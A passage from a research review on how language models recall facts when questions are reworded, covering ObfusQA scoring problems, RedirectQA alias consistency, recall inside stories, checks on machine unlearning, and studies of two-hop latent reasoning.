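Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, measured how often a similar rule rejects correct answers. They used HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one Wikipedia passage, and counted a response as correct if it contained a listed answer anywhere. Of 200 responses, the rule rejected 36 (18%) that were correct in meaning. The mismatches included "3" against "three" and "Bill Clinton" against "William Jefferson Clinton". *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a model answers "the FBI" but the key has the bureau's full name. ObfusQA's rule is stricter than the one Gao and colleagues tested, since it also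 rejects a correct answer inside a longer sentence.

Exact match can distort comparisons between models as well as lower their scores. In *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*, Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) had people grade 1,288 answers to reading-comprehension questions from eight open models. The exact-match marks had an average correlation of only 0.22 with the human grades, where 1 would be perfect. Marks from Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model used as a judge, reached 0.85. On Quoref, one of the four question sets, Mixtral 8x7B scored 13.9% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 61.0% by exact match. With the judge, they scored 81.2% and 89.7%, which reduced the gap from 47 points to less than 9. The study prompted the models to reason step by step, which tends to produce long answers.

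These error rates don't carry over to ObfusQA, because TriviaQA lists alternative forms for many of its answers and the few-shot and chain-of-thought prompts both ask for a bare answer. But a pessimistic assumption would be that the rule wrongly rejected 18% of GPT-4o's zero-shot responses to the reworded questions and none of its responses to the base questions. The real fall would then be 24 points instead of 42 on DI, and 3.5 points instead of 21.5 on NEI. So faulty scoring is very unlikely to explain the whole fall on DI, but it could explain most of the fall on NEI.

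The usual alternative is to give a language model the question, the listed answer and the response, and have it judge whether the response matches the listed answer in meaning. Gao and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for this and found that it wrongly rejected 17 of the 400 answers they checked. In *ListQA*, a model judge agreed with human graders on 92.8% of 3,313 list entries from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen 3.5.

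A judge that makes few mistakes can still make most of them in one direction. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), the judge agreed with the authors' labels on 93% of responses, but when it was wrong, it had nearly always rejected a correct answer. It understated Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by an estimated 6.3 points on ordinary prompts and 9.3 points on prompts that included a cue to the answer. A judge could also wrongly reject answers to reworded questions more often than answers to base questions, so anyone who rescores ObfusQA should check a sample of each type by hand.

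### Three measurements inside small models

Ghosh and colleagues also looked for signs of difficulty inside two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B v0.1. They chose small models because their hardware was limited. Both models did poorly on ObfusQA, and their internal behavior may differ from GPT-4o's.

P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", is a model's own estimate of the probability that it will answer a question correctly, a measure Kadavath and colleagues described in 2022. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell on the reworded questions, most of all on DI and CO. If the estimates are accurate, the model can partly predict its own failures. The cause of those failures would still be unclear, because P(IK) should also fall when a question is ambiguous or has no correct answer. P(IK) would be more useful if people also checked each question for such flaws, because low values on the sound questions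 would be evidence of a real difficulty.

The second measurement, Min-K%++, is a membership test, meaning that it tries to tell whether a text was in a model's training data. It gives each token in the text a score

s = (log p − μ) / σ

where p is the probability that the model assigned to that token, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the log probability over all the tokens the model might have produced at that point. The test then averages the lowest K% of these scores. The idea is that even the most surprising tokens of a familiar text will not surprise the model very much.

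Ghosh and colleagues report the results as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen text from the training data gets a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside it. Random guessing would give 50%. For Llama, base questions scored 47–55% and CO questions 38–44%. For Mistral, base questions fell from 53% to about 50%, while the rewordings mostly lay between 42% and 52%. Values this close to 50% show hardly any sign of membership, although Ghosh and colleagues conclude that simpler questions show clearer signs of it. Where the values are clearly below 50%, something other than membership, such as length or style, is probably affecting the scores.

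The test was also unnecessary for the rewordings. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote them, was released after both Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, so the rewordings can't have been in either model's training data.

Borah and colleagues ran the same test on Llama 3.1 8B with their logic puzzles, and the scores moved in the opposite direction. AUROC rose from 49–53% on the base puzzles to 56–59% on the reworded formal-logic ones, and reached 82% on the hardest family puzzles. They interpret this as greater reliance on memorised patterns. A more likely explanation is that chains like "great-grandfather's only grandson's son" are easy to predict because they are repetitive, whether or not they were in the model's training data.

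The third measurement follows a question through the model's layers. At each layer ℓ the model represents every token t by a long list of numbers, the hidden state h. Ghosh and colleagues take the length, or norm, of each of these vectors and average over the T tokens in the question:

n̄(ℓ) = (1/T) Σ ‖h(ℓ, t)‖

The average norm dropped at layer 14 for "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" and at layer 12 for all three rewordings. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that the model compresses the harder questions too early and loses detail.

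This is one question in four versions, and the NEI version doesn't clearly ask for Jupiter. The average also depends on the length of the question. In many models of this kind, the first token has a far larger norm than the others, and its weight in the average falls from a tenth to a hundredth as the question grows from ten tokens to a hundred. A smaller norm need not mean less information, since the direction of the vector also carries information. A fairer comparison would use many questions and include plain ones padded to the same length as the rewordings.

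### No scores from newer models

No one appears to have published ObfusQA results for GPT-5, the other leading models of late 2025, or any model released in 2026. The scores above therefore come from models that their makers have since replaced several times.

The closest later evidence comes from logic puzzles that Borah and colleagues reworded. GPT-4o lost 47% of its zero-shot accuracy on the reworded puzzles, close to its loss on ObfusQA. GPT-5 lost 27% and o4-mini about 21%, so newer reasoning models may handle reworded questions better in general. However, Gemini 2.5 Pro, also a reasoning model, lost more than 40% under every prompt.

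These results are hard to apply to trivia. A logic puzzle supplies the facts the model needs, so a wrong answer is weak evidence of poor recall. The averages also include number series in which the researchers replaced each number with a planet's name, a sum of character codes or an MD5 hash (a random-looking string of 32 characters). GPT-4o lost 87% of its accuracy on those series, which lowers its average considerably.

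Anyone can rerun ObfusQA, because the questions are on Hugging Face under a licence that allows free reuse, so newer models may have been trained on them. A rerun would be more informative if it included fresh rewordings of the same base questions, because a model that had memorised the published versions would score higher on those than on the new ones.

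## Another name or another sentence: RedirectQA and recall through context

Each ObfusQA rewording changes the names, the length, the sentence structure and sometimes the question itself. Two studies from 2026 change much less, which makes it easier to tell what caused a wrong answer. One swaps a single name in the question, and the other puts the question into a two-sentence story.

### One fact under two names

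*Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) introduces RedirectQA, a question set built from Wikipedia's redirects. A redirect is a page title that sends the reader to an article with a different title, as "NYT" leads to "The New York Times". The article's own title is the canonical name. Replacing the canonical name with a redirect turns "What is David Guetta's occupation?" into "What is Jack Back's occupation?", because Guetta also records as Jack Back. Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023, answered "DJ" to the first question and "actor" to the second.

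Earlier tests mostly left out alternative names for the subject of a question. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (2025) mentions one benchmark that accepts alternative names in answers, but found no analysis of alternative names for subjects.

The facts in RedirectQA come from Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object (David Guetta, occupation, DJ). Nishida and colleagues sampled 500,000 facts covering 16 relations, kept those whose subject had a suitable redirect, and removed some of the most common kinds of redirect. That left 14,672 facts and 15,888 pairs, each matching a canonical name with an alternative. Each question is phrased in two ways, for a total of 61,120 questions.

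Some redirects aren't alternative names. A book's title may lead to the article on its author, for instance. The researchers therefore chose by hand 33 redirect categories that clearly mark another way of writing the same name or another name for the same thing. They sorted these into three groups, and some names belong to more than one:

- Alternative names and abbreviations (8,667), such as "Stevland Hardaway Judkins" for Stevie Wonder.
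- Spelling variants (4,928), such as "J M Coetzee" for J. M. Coetzee.
- Typical errors (2,884), such as "Christian Ronaldo" for Cristiano Ronaldo.

Preserving the answer is much easier here than in ObfusQA, since a person has the same occupation under any name. However, a surname or a set of initials can belong to several people or organisations. Nishida and colleagues dropped any alternative name that matched another entity's main English label in Wikidata, but this check could miss a match with another entity's secondary name. Some errors on short names may therefore come from reasonable readings of an ambiguous question.

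The scoring is also more lenient than ObfusQA's exact match, because a response counts as correct if it contains any accepted name for the answer.

### How often the answer changes

Nishida and colleagues call a pair consistent if the model gets both questions right or both wrong. A model that knows nothing would be perfectly consistent by this measure, so they separately report the retention rate. This is the share of pairs where the model also answered the other question correctly, among those where it answered the canonical question correctly.

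They first tried the idea on Pythia-12B with 14,489 pairs built from PopQA, an older question set. The results were:

| | Right with canonical name | Wrong with canonical name |
|---|---|---|
| Right with alternative name | 4,285 | 608 |
| Wrong with alternative name | 2,821 | 6,775 |

Changing the name changed whether the answer was correct in 23.7% of pairs. That figure understates how often the change affected facts the model could recall, because nearly half of all pairs were wrong both times. Pythia-12B was right with the canonical name in 7,106 pairs, and it was still right with the alternative in 4,285 of them (60%). The pairs cover only 4,292 facts, so a subject with many obscure aliases counts many times.

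The main experiment used 13 models, the newest from 2025. Ten have public training text and come from the Pythia, OpenSciRef and OLMo 2 families; the other three are Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 30B and GPT-4o mini. All were most consistent on spelling variants and generally least consistent on alternative names and abbreviations, with typical errors in between. Initialisms like "NYT" were especially hard. Long versions of a name were easier, perhaps because they often contain the familiar one. In several families, larger models were more consistent, though not always, and no model was fully consistent.

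The pattern was much the same with the second phrasing of each question, which fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that ordinary rephrasing made no significant difference. The name used for a question's subject seems to matter more than the wording of the rest of the question.

Some newer models handle misspellings well, at least of very famous names. Wang and Song made a single edit to each of their 995 celebrity names and asked models whether the result resembled the name of someone they knew. In October 2026, Gemini 3.8 Flash linked 95.3% of the misspelled names to the right person, GPT-5.6 Luna 79.2% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 66.0%. This task is easier than RedirectQA's because the question was about near matches. Claude's lower score may partly reflect caution, since it also claimed to recognise far fewer made-up names than the other two.

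*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) offers some evidence of how a model could treat several spellings as one name. It located single neurons in Qwen2.5-7B that each respond to a particular entity. Most misspellings and rephrasings of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron, and variants of "FBI" also shared one. The effect was much less reliable in other model families, so this can't be a general explanation. "FBI" is one of the best-known abbreviations in English, and a model may have no such neuron for obscure initials.

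Nishida and colleagues also asked Pythia-12B directly whether two names referred to the same thing, with questions like "Is NYT an initialism for The New York Times?" It accepted only 33% of the true pairs and rejected 71% of the false ones, for an average of 52%, barely better than guessing. But Pythia-12B was trained only to continue text and may be bad at yes-or-no questions. It did about equally well on initialisms and long names, although it handled them very differently when asked for facts.

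### When the less usual name works better

In the PopQA trial, 608 pairs had a wrong answer for the canonical name and a right one for the alternative. For example, Pythia-12B said that José García Castro played baseball, but correctly said that "Pepillo II", the same man, played soccer. Nishida and colleagues conclude that a model does not always recall a fact best from the title Wikipedia's editors prefer. That is plausible, because official labels can be unnatural. *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* points out that Wikidata's Russian label for Tolstoy puts the surname first, as a bureaucratic form would.

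But guessing could produce the same result. Numbered nicknames were common in Spanish football, so a model might guess that "Pepillo II" was a footballer even if he never appeared in its training data. Both wrong occupations that Nishida and colleagues print are "actor", which looks like a default guess, and the same guess would count as recall for someone who really was an actor. Relations with many possible answers, such as place of birth, are better evidence of recall because a lucky guess is less likely.

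### Common names and well-known subjects

A model may fail on an alternative name because the name was rare in its training text. To test this, Nishida and colleagues used the ten models with public training data and a program that links phrases in a text to Wikipedia articles. For each question, they counted how often the subject appears in the training text under any name (entity frequency) and how often the exact name in the question appears (surface frequency). For "Edson Arantes do Nascimento", the entity frequency includes every mention of Pelé.

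Both counts were above zero for only about 4,300 of the 30,560 combinations of fact and name, so the analysis leaves out the rarest names. For Pythia-12B, accuracy had a correlation of 0.22 with the logarithm of entity frequency and 0.18 with the logarithm of surface frequency. Both correlations are weak, and entity frequency accounts for less than 5% of the variation in accuracy (0.22² ≈ 0.048).

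Because well-known subjects also tend to have common names, the researchers calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two quantities are related once a third is held fixed. With E for the logarithm of entity frequency, S for that of surface frequency and A for accuracy, the formula is

ρ(E, A | S) = (ρ_EA − ρ_ES ρ_SA) / √((1 − ρ_ES²)(1 − ρ_SA²))

Text about "Pelé" probably helps a model answer questions about Edson Arantes do Nascimento. For Pythia-12B on alternative names, the value for entity frequency was 0.15 with surface frequency held fixed, while the value for surface frequency was 0.06 with entity frequency held fixed. If the model stored a separate set of facts under each name, the frequency of other names would make no difference and the first value would be close to zero. On canonical names, surface frequency had almost no separate effect (−0.01).

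On alternative names, surface frequency had the larger correlation in the largest OLMo 2 model. Between the 1B and 32B versions, the correlation for entity frequency fell from 0.125 to 0.065, while the correlation for surface frequency rose from 0.084 to 0.114. These small correlations can't establish a cause, and well-known subjects may also have facts that are easier to guess. *LMEnt* (2025) reports that, among facts that appeared more than ten times, those a model got right had slightly more training passages that named both the subject and the answer outright, instead of using an alias or a pronoun.

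In stronger models, rarity seems to affect recall much more than storage. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the most-viewed and least-viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones. Without written reasoning, it recalled 84.6% of the encoded popular facts but only 63.3% of the encoded rare ones. Reasoning added 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. Reasoning might also help with rare names, but RedirectQA limited the open models' answers to 15 tokens, which leaves no room for it.

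### The same question inside a story

In *Evaluating Contextually Mediated Factual Recall in Multilingual Large Language Models*, Liu, Xiong and Schütze (2026) kept the subject's name and changed the sentence around it. Their direct question about a capital is "Where is Germany's capital located?" In the story version, Alex arrives in Germany and heads to "the country's political capital", and the question is which city Alex goes to. The model has to resolve "the country" to Germany, identify Alex's destination as its capital, and then recall Berlin.

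Liu and colleagues say they introduce the subject indirectly, but all nine of their templates still contain its usual name. The model doesn't have to work out that the country is Germany, as it would if the story described the country without naming it. The study therefore tests how recall changes with the sentence around the name more than whether the model can identify an unnamed subject.

It covers 1,742 facts in English, Arabic, Japanese, Korean and Chinese. The nine open models, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families of 2024 and 2025, have 1 to 12 billion parameters. Each prompt included three solved examples of the same relation, and a response counted as correct only if it began with the accepted answer. The table shows the nine models' average English scores, in percent.

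| Relation | Facts | Direct question | Story | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | 336 | 90.3 | 85.0 | −5.3 |
| Headquarters location | 51 | 81.3 | 76.5 | −4.8 |
| Native language | 130 | 94.9 | 90.8 | −4.1 |
| Capital of | 212 | 81.6 | 78.6 | −3.0 |
| Languages spoken | 104 | 82.0 | 80.8 | −1.2 |
| Official language | 602 | 66.3 | 65.6 | −0.7 |
| Continent | 212 | 90.6 | 91.9 | +1.3 |
| Country of citizenship | 60 | 78.0 | 79.3 | +1.3 |
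| Manufacturer | 35 | 71.1 | 74.9 | +3.8 |

In English, a story lowered recall by only 1.4 points on average, and three of the nine relations improved, so Liu and colleagues' conclusion that a story consistently makes recall worse is too strong. The gain on manufacturers amounts to little more than one question. Losses could be larger in other languages. Scores on the native-language relation fell by about 6 points in Japanese, 7 in Chinese, 8 in Arabic and 11 in Korean. As Liu and colleagues suggest, recall of continents may hold up well because there are so few to choose from.

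The wording of the capital template may have caused part of the largest English loss. The relation has 336 facts, but there are only about 200 countries, so some subjects are presumably states, provinces or former countries. If Alex arrives in Bavaria and heads to the country's political capital, Berlin is a better answer than Munich. The word "political" also makes the prompt ambiguous for the Netherlands, where the capital is Amsterdam but the government sits in The Hague.

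This would help explain an odd result for model size. With the stories in English, Llama's average loss over the nine relations shrank from 4.7 points at 1B to almost nothing at 8B. Gemma's average loss also shrank, from 4.0 points at 1B to 1.2 at 12B, but its loss on capitals grew from 6 to 12 points. A model that reads more carefully would be more likely to give the national capital and be marked wrong. Qwen had no average loss at its smallest or largest size.

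For the three most affected relations, Liu and colleagues also count the facts that a model got right in the direct question but wrong in the story. Llama 3.1 8B missed 13 of the 309 capitals it had right in the direct question, keeping 96%, and Gemma 3 12B missed 43 of 311, keeping 86%. On ObfusQA's NEI versions, GPT-4o kept at most 68% of its correct answers. The facts and models differ, but much smaller models kept a far larger share of their correct answers when the subject's name stayed in the question.

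Changing the personal names made no consistent difference. The main experiment used invented names that do not appear in large collections of web text. Liu and colleagues then replaced them with 50 common names from each of the five languages. In the English stories, each model's overall accuracy varied by at most about one point between the five sets of names. This is unsurprising, because the answer doesn't depend on who Alex, the traveller, is. In RedirectQA, the model needs the name to identify the person whose occupation or birthplace it must recall.

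### Checking whether a model has forgotten

Rewording can also test machine unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model, for example after a privacy request. If the model fails the plain question but answers a reworded one, the knowledge is still there. Shah, Hu and Le (2025), in *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers*, applied two unlearning methods to four open models to remove knowledge of Harry Potter and, separately, of US senators. They then asked each question plainly and in the voice of an authority, such as a Hogwarts records official confirming which house Draco Malfoy was in. The official-sounding version recovered more facts in 14 of 16 comparisons. After one method, Llama 3.1 8B recalled the fact in 16% of the plain Harry Potter questions and 33% of the official-sounding ones. Some of the gain may come from extra clues, because the official-sounding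 versions also tended to mention more, or better connected, people and places from the subject.

Other checks leave out the name. *ShadowBench* (Maharjan and Liu, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on questions that the model had answered correctly from a description before unlearning. One unlearning method sharply reduced its answers to direct questions, but the model still got 65% of the name-free ones right, and the name it was meant to forget appeared in its written reasoning in 92% of cases. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) used aliases, descriptions and other indirect prompts on Llama 3.1 8B. These recovered the target in 64% of cases before unlearning and in 70–75% after three of the five methods. The paper's own method cut the rate to 20%, but the competing methods had not been tuned to resist such prompts.

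When a test asks for the same fact in many wordings, its results should be compared with the original model's, because more attempts give more chances of a correct answer. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used nine paraphrases of each question, along with prompts that first showed the model unrelated questions, and counted a fact as remembered if any version worked. This raised measured accuracy by 6–28% for unlearned models, but also by 17% for the original model. Only a rise above 17%, such as the 28% one, may therefore be a sign that unlearning suppressed the answer to the plain question without removing the fact.

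## Descriptions in place of names: two-hop questions

RedirectQA's questions and the stories about Alex all name their subject, even if the name is unusual. Replacing the name with a description produces what researchers call a two-hop question. In the NEI version of the telephone question, the first hop leads from the description to the telephone, which is the bridge entity, and the second leads from the telephone to Bell.

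### How two good steps make a worse score

Let b be the chance that a model identifies the bridge entity, and r the chance that it recalls the fact once it has done so. Then

accuracy through the bridge = b × r

Suppose a model identifies 80% of the bridge entities and recalls 90% of the facts when given the name. It will answer 90% of the base questions but only 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the reworded ones. This 18-point drop comes entirely from failures to identify the bridge entity. Identifying only about two-thirds of the described entities would likewise produce GPT-4o's drop from 68% to 46% on ObfusQA's NEI questions.

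Some NEI questions have more than two hops. The one about Emilio Estevez's birthplace describes him as the son of the narrator of "Apocalypse Now", so the model must get from the film to Martin Sheen, from Sheen to his son, and from the son to a country. If the model gets each of the first two steps right 80% of the time and the last 90% of the time, its accuracy on the whole question drops to 58%.

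A model can also be right without the bridge. If g is the chance of a correct answer when the model has not identified the bridge entity, the full formula is

accuracy = b × r + (1 − b) × g

A model that picks at random from four names has a g of 25%, which would raise the score from 72% to 77%. Dividing 77% by 0.9, as if the score reflected only two-step recall, would suggest that the model had identified 86% of the bridge entities instead of 80%. A model can also skip a step by association. Texts about Bell often mention speaking over long distances, so a phrase about this may lead the model to "Bell" directly.

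Another problem with the formula is that researchers usually estimate r by asking a question that contains the bridge entity's name. When a model identifies the telephone without writing its name, recall may be harder because the word "telephone" appears nowhere in the text. Press and colleagues (2023) called the resulting loss the compositionality gap, which is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong even though it can answer both single questions.

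### Facts learned in the other direction

To answer a question that uses a description in place of a name, a model often has to recall a fact in the less common direction. An encyclopaedia article starts with a name and then describes the thing, while an NEI question starts with the description. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that a model trained on "A is B" may fail to infer "B is A".

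*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) reports an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on sentences about invented celebrities. GPT-4 made up the names and descriptions, and the researchers paired them at random. One sentence states that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". When a prompt gave a description like this and asked for the name, a model trained only on sentences that put the name first was no more likely to produce the right name than random words.

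Part of the cause is that most language models learn to predict each word from the words before it, so a sentence that begins with a name trains them only to go from the name to the description. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama, which is trained this way, with GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in a text. GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task and Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 points.

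Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards with names left intact. This greatly improved performance on reversal tasks. They argue that more data alone won't remove the problem, because most facts are rare even in a very large text collection, and a rare fact may appear in only one direction.

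Reversal is a smaller problem for well-known facts in recent models. In Calderon and colleagues' test, GPT-5 lost only about nine points when the question reversed the source's order. Most of ObfusQA's subjects are famous, and plenty of text presents Bell and his invention in either order. The reversal curse therefore probably explains only a small part of the NEI losses, though perhaps a larger part for 2024 models than it would for GPT-5.

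### Signs of two steps in Llama 2

In *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024), Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues looked for evidence that a model takes both steps when it has to answer immediately. They wrote 45,595 prompts of 52 types, such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder. They tested three sizes of Llama 2, a model from 2023.

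For the first step, they read the model's hidden state at the end of the description and measured how strongly it pointed to the bridge entity:

recall at layer ℓ = log p(first token of the bridge entity's name)

Here p is the probability that the model would output that token if it had to produce its next word from layer ℓ. The researchers then replaced "Superstition" with a song by someone else, such as "Thriller". The original song gave the higher value in up to 71% of cases for the 7-billion-parameter model and up to 78% for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

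To test the second step, they adjusted the hidden state to strengthen the recall of Stevie Wonder and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". The predictions moved closer in 64% of cases for the smallest model, 65% for the middle one and 61% for the largest. So the larger models were better at identifying the bridge entity but no better at using it.

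These percentages come from the best layer of each model, which inflates them slightly. They also measure tendencies inside the model, and a tendency towards Stevie Wonder's mother may be too weak for the model to output her name. Results varied widely by type of prompt. The largest model showed strong signs of both steps on 12 of the 52 types.

### Questions without shortcuts

Correct answers are hard to interpret when a model could have reached them by a shortcut. For example, the answer to "Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born?" is the United States. The model is meant to recall that she was born in 1984 and then which country hosted that year's Games, but it could answer "United States" just because she is American.

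Yang, Kassner and colleagues built SOCRATES, a question set that leaves such items out, for *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024). They dropped every question whose starting name and answer appeared together in any of about 4.8 billion documents. They also did not count a correct answer if the model gave the same one when the name was missing from the question. The models' average score was about three times as high on a comparison set without these precautions. In an earlier question set that others had used for two-hop tests, the subject and answer of 85% of the items appeared together in at least one document of a single training collection.

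SOCRATES has 7,232 questions. A model's score is the share of two-hop questions it answers correctly among those where it recalls both facts separately, so missing facts don't lower the score. Of 41 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored highest when they had to answer immediately, at 8.4% and 7.6%.

Those totals are a poor guide to two-hop questions in general, because accuracy depends heavily on the type of bridge entity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 82.6% and GPT-4o 84.5% when it was a country, but 6.7% and 5.7% when it was a year. The totals are low because about 96% of the questions in SOCRATES go through a year and only 166 go through a country. Yang and colleagues suggest that facts about a country more often appear together, or already combined, in the models' training text. The bridge entities in ObfusQA are mostly of types that SOCRATES doesn't include, such as devices, chapels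 and actors.

When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, its score on SOCRATES rose from 7.6% to 92.8%, and the type of bridge entity made much less difference. This makes sense, because once the model has written "1984", it only has to answer an ordinary question about the 1984 Olympics.

### Invented facts

Filtering web documents can't prove that a model never read the combined fact elsewhere. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing the facts. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o on 693 pairs of facts, for example that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question (where was Russ's spouse born?) and its answer. They used the two-hop questions for the other 243 pairs as the test.

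The models learned the individual facts almost perfectly and could usually combine them when they reasoned step by step. When they had to answer immediately, all four models did no better than chance. They did better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or when both were in the prompt.

In a further experiment, the researchers invented only the first fact. They taught Llama 3 8B that the favourite programming language of a fictional person, Nadia Hassan-Virtanen, is Scala, and then asked questions about the language without naming it, such as who created Nadia's favourite programming language. The model had to recall the second fact, that Martin Odersky created Scala, from its original training. Over 17 sets of this kind, it recalled more than 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and correctly answered about 20% of the two-hop questions.

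The formula predicts about 64% accuracy if the model combines the two steps without error. The model scored 20%, less than a third of that. But 20% was still clearly above chance, and no shortcut from Nadia to Odersky could have existed before the experiment, so this result is the best evidence here that a model can take both steps silently.

In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) controlled all of their models' training data. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. One model correctly answered 97% of plain questions about these people but only about 1% of two-hop questions, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Making the model six times larger didn't help.

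They then added training text that gave facts about some people indirectly, through a friend or an enemy. With the best mixture, the model correctly answered 76% of new two-hop questions about those people, but only 1–2% of questions about people who had never appeared in such text. The added text also had to leave out the name of the bridge entity, as the test questions do. When the text always included the name, accuracy stayed at 2%.

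Karmim and colleagues conclude that models learn such combinations separately for each person and don't acquire a general skill. This might also explain the difference between Balesni's two experiments. Much ordinary text connects facts about Scala, whereas Hay appears only in the sentences the researchers wrote. However, the largest model Karmim and colleagues trained has 774 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and real text connects facts in many more ways than friendship and enmity.

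### Larger models and written reasoning

By January 2026, some large models could answer a fair number of two-hop questions without writing out any intermediate steps. An example is "Which element has an atomic number equal to Nikola Tesla's age at death?" (Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon.) Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-hop questions like this and 34% of three-hop ones. Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, and GPT-4, from 2023, answered about 10% and 4%. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

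Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4 reached those scores with a count from 1 to 300 added to each question. The count contains no information, but it gives a model more computation before it must answer. Without it, Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell to 46% and 18%, and Opus 4's to 17% and 5%. Gemini's results are less certain because its reasoning can't be switched off. Responses with visible reasoning counted as wrong, but some hidden reasoning may have gone unnoticed.

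Claude Opus 4.5 is the clearest evidence of where the loss occurs, since almost all of its errors came from combining facts that it knew. It answered 99.7% of the single steps correctly, so the formula predicts about 99% on two-hop questions. Yet it did worse than Opus 4 when it had to answer immediately. When it could reason first, it got 96.8% of the whole set right, including the three- and four-hop questions. Google and Anthropic have since released newer models, which may do better.

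### What happens between the steps

*Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation for such errors based on the fixed order in which a model's layers process text. Biran and colleagues found that the lower layers identify the bridge entity and the upper layers then use it to find the second fact. If the model identifies the bridge entity late, the remaining layers may not contain the information it needs.

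To test this, they took a hidden state from a later layer and fed it back into an earlier one, which gives the model another chance to look up the second fact. This produced the correct answer in many cases where the model had been wrong, so in those cases the model evidently had the fact but failed to retrieve it.

The order of the layers can't explain everything, though. Balesni and colleagues made Llama 3 8B learn the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in the layers above them, but its two-hop accuracy without reasoning did not improve. They also point out that if facts were spread evenly over the layers, about half the pairs would be in the right order by luck. Accuracy would then be about 50%, but their models scored at chance.

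Another cause they suggest is that a model represents the same name in two ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an answer. When it learns where Hay was born, it learns to use "Hay" as the starting point for a search. If the model has to get from the first fact to the second without writing the name, the two representations may not match. This is still a hypothesis, but it would explain why writing the name down helps so much.

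In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, the state's capital. Balesni and colleagues summarise the finding as a real two-step route with a shortcut operating alongside it. A correct answer may therefore come partly from each route, so even examining the model's internals may not settle whether it really identified the bridge entity.

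### When people forget the name

People also write two-hop questions when a name is on the tip of their tongue, describing a film or a book in the hope that someone can identify it. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026), in *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking*, tried to improve search results for such descriptions. They first had a small model, Mistral 7B, rewrite each description as a short list of search terms.

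In a sample of 100 queries, the researchers checked what the model did with indirect references such as "the author of" a book. It paraphrased 94.68% of them, replaced 1.06% with a name, and deleted or kept the rest. These percentages are consistent with a total of 94 references, which would mean the model replaced only one with a name.

Mistral may have been able to identify the others. The prompt told it to use no outside knowledge and never to "guess, invent, or infer entities" that the query didn't mention or clearly imply. A model that followed these instructions would leave most references unresolved even if it knew every name. The rewriting still helped the search, placing the right page among the first 1,000 results for 63% of queries, compared with 52% at best for the original wording.

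WhatsThatBook, a collection of 14,441 requests from people trying to find a book, shows what indirect questions look like in real use. The average request is 156 words long, which is longer than the average CO version in ObfusQA. Requests to identify a book or film often include irrelevant details, such as where the person was when they saw the film, and false memories, such as the wrong actor. ObfusQA's long questions and false details are therefore less artificial than they look, although the false details in real requests are mistakes rather than attempts to mislead.

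Vague descriptions are also hard for models to resolve. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues report that on BLUR, a set of difficult tip-of-the-tongue questions, people scored 98%, while models of GPT-4o's generation scored about 56%. This is a weakness in the first step, identifying what is described. Most of the two-hop experiments make that step easy by using exact descriptions such as "the singer of 'Superstition'", which a model can resolve if it has learned about the song.

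### How much of an NEI failure this explains

For models that answer immediately, trouble with the two steps could explain the whole NEI loss. If anything, the loss is smaller than the SOCRATES results would lead one to expect. GPT-4o may have kept as many as 68% of its correct answers on the NEI questions, whereas it combined only 7.6% of the facts it knew in SOCRATES. One reason for the difference is that years are unusually hard bridge entities. Another is that Ghosh and colleagues did not exclude shortcuts. Their NEI question about the Vatican's most sacred chamber asks for a painter whose name appears alongside the chamber's in many texts. A model could associate the Vatican and biblical scenes with Michelangelo without identifying the Sistine Chapel, so a correct NEI answer is weak evidence that the model took both steps.

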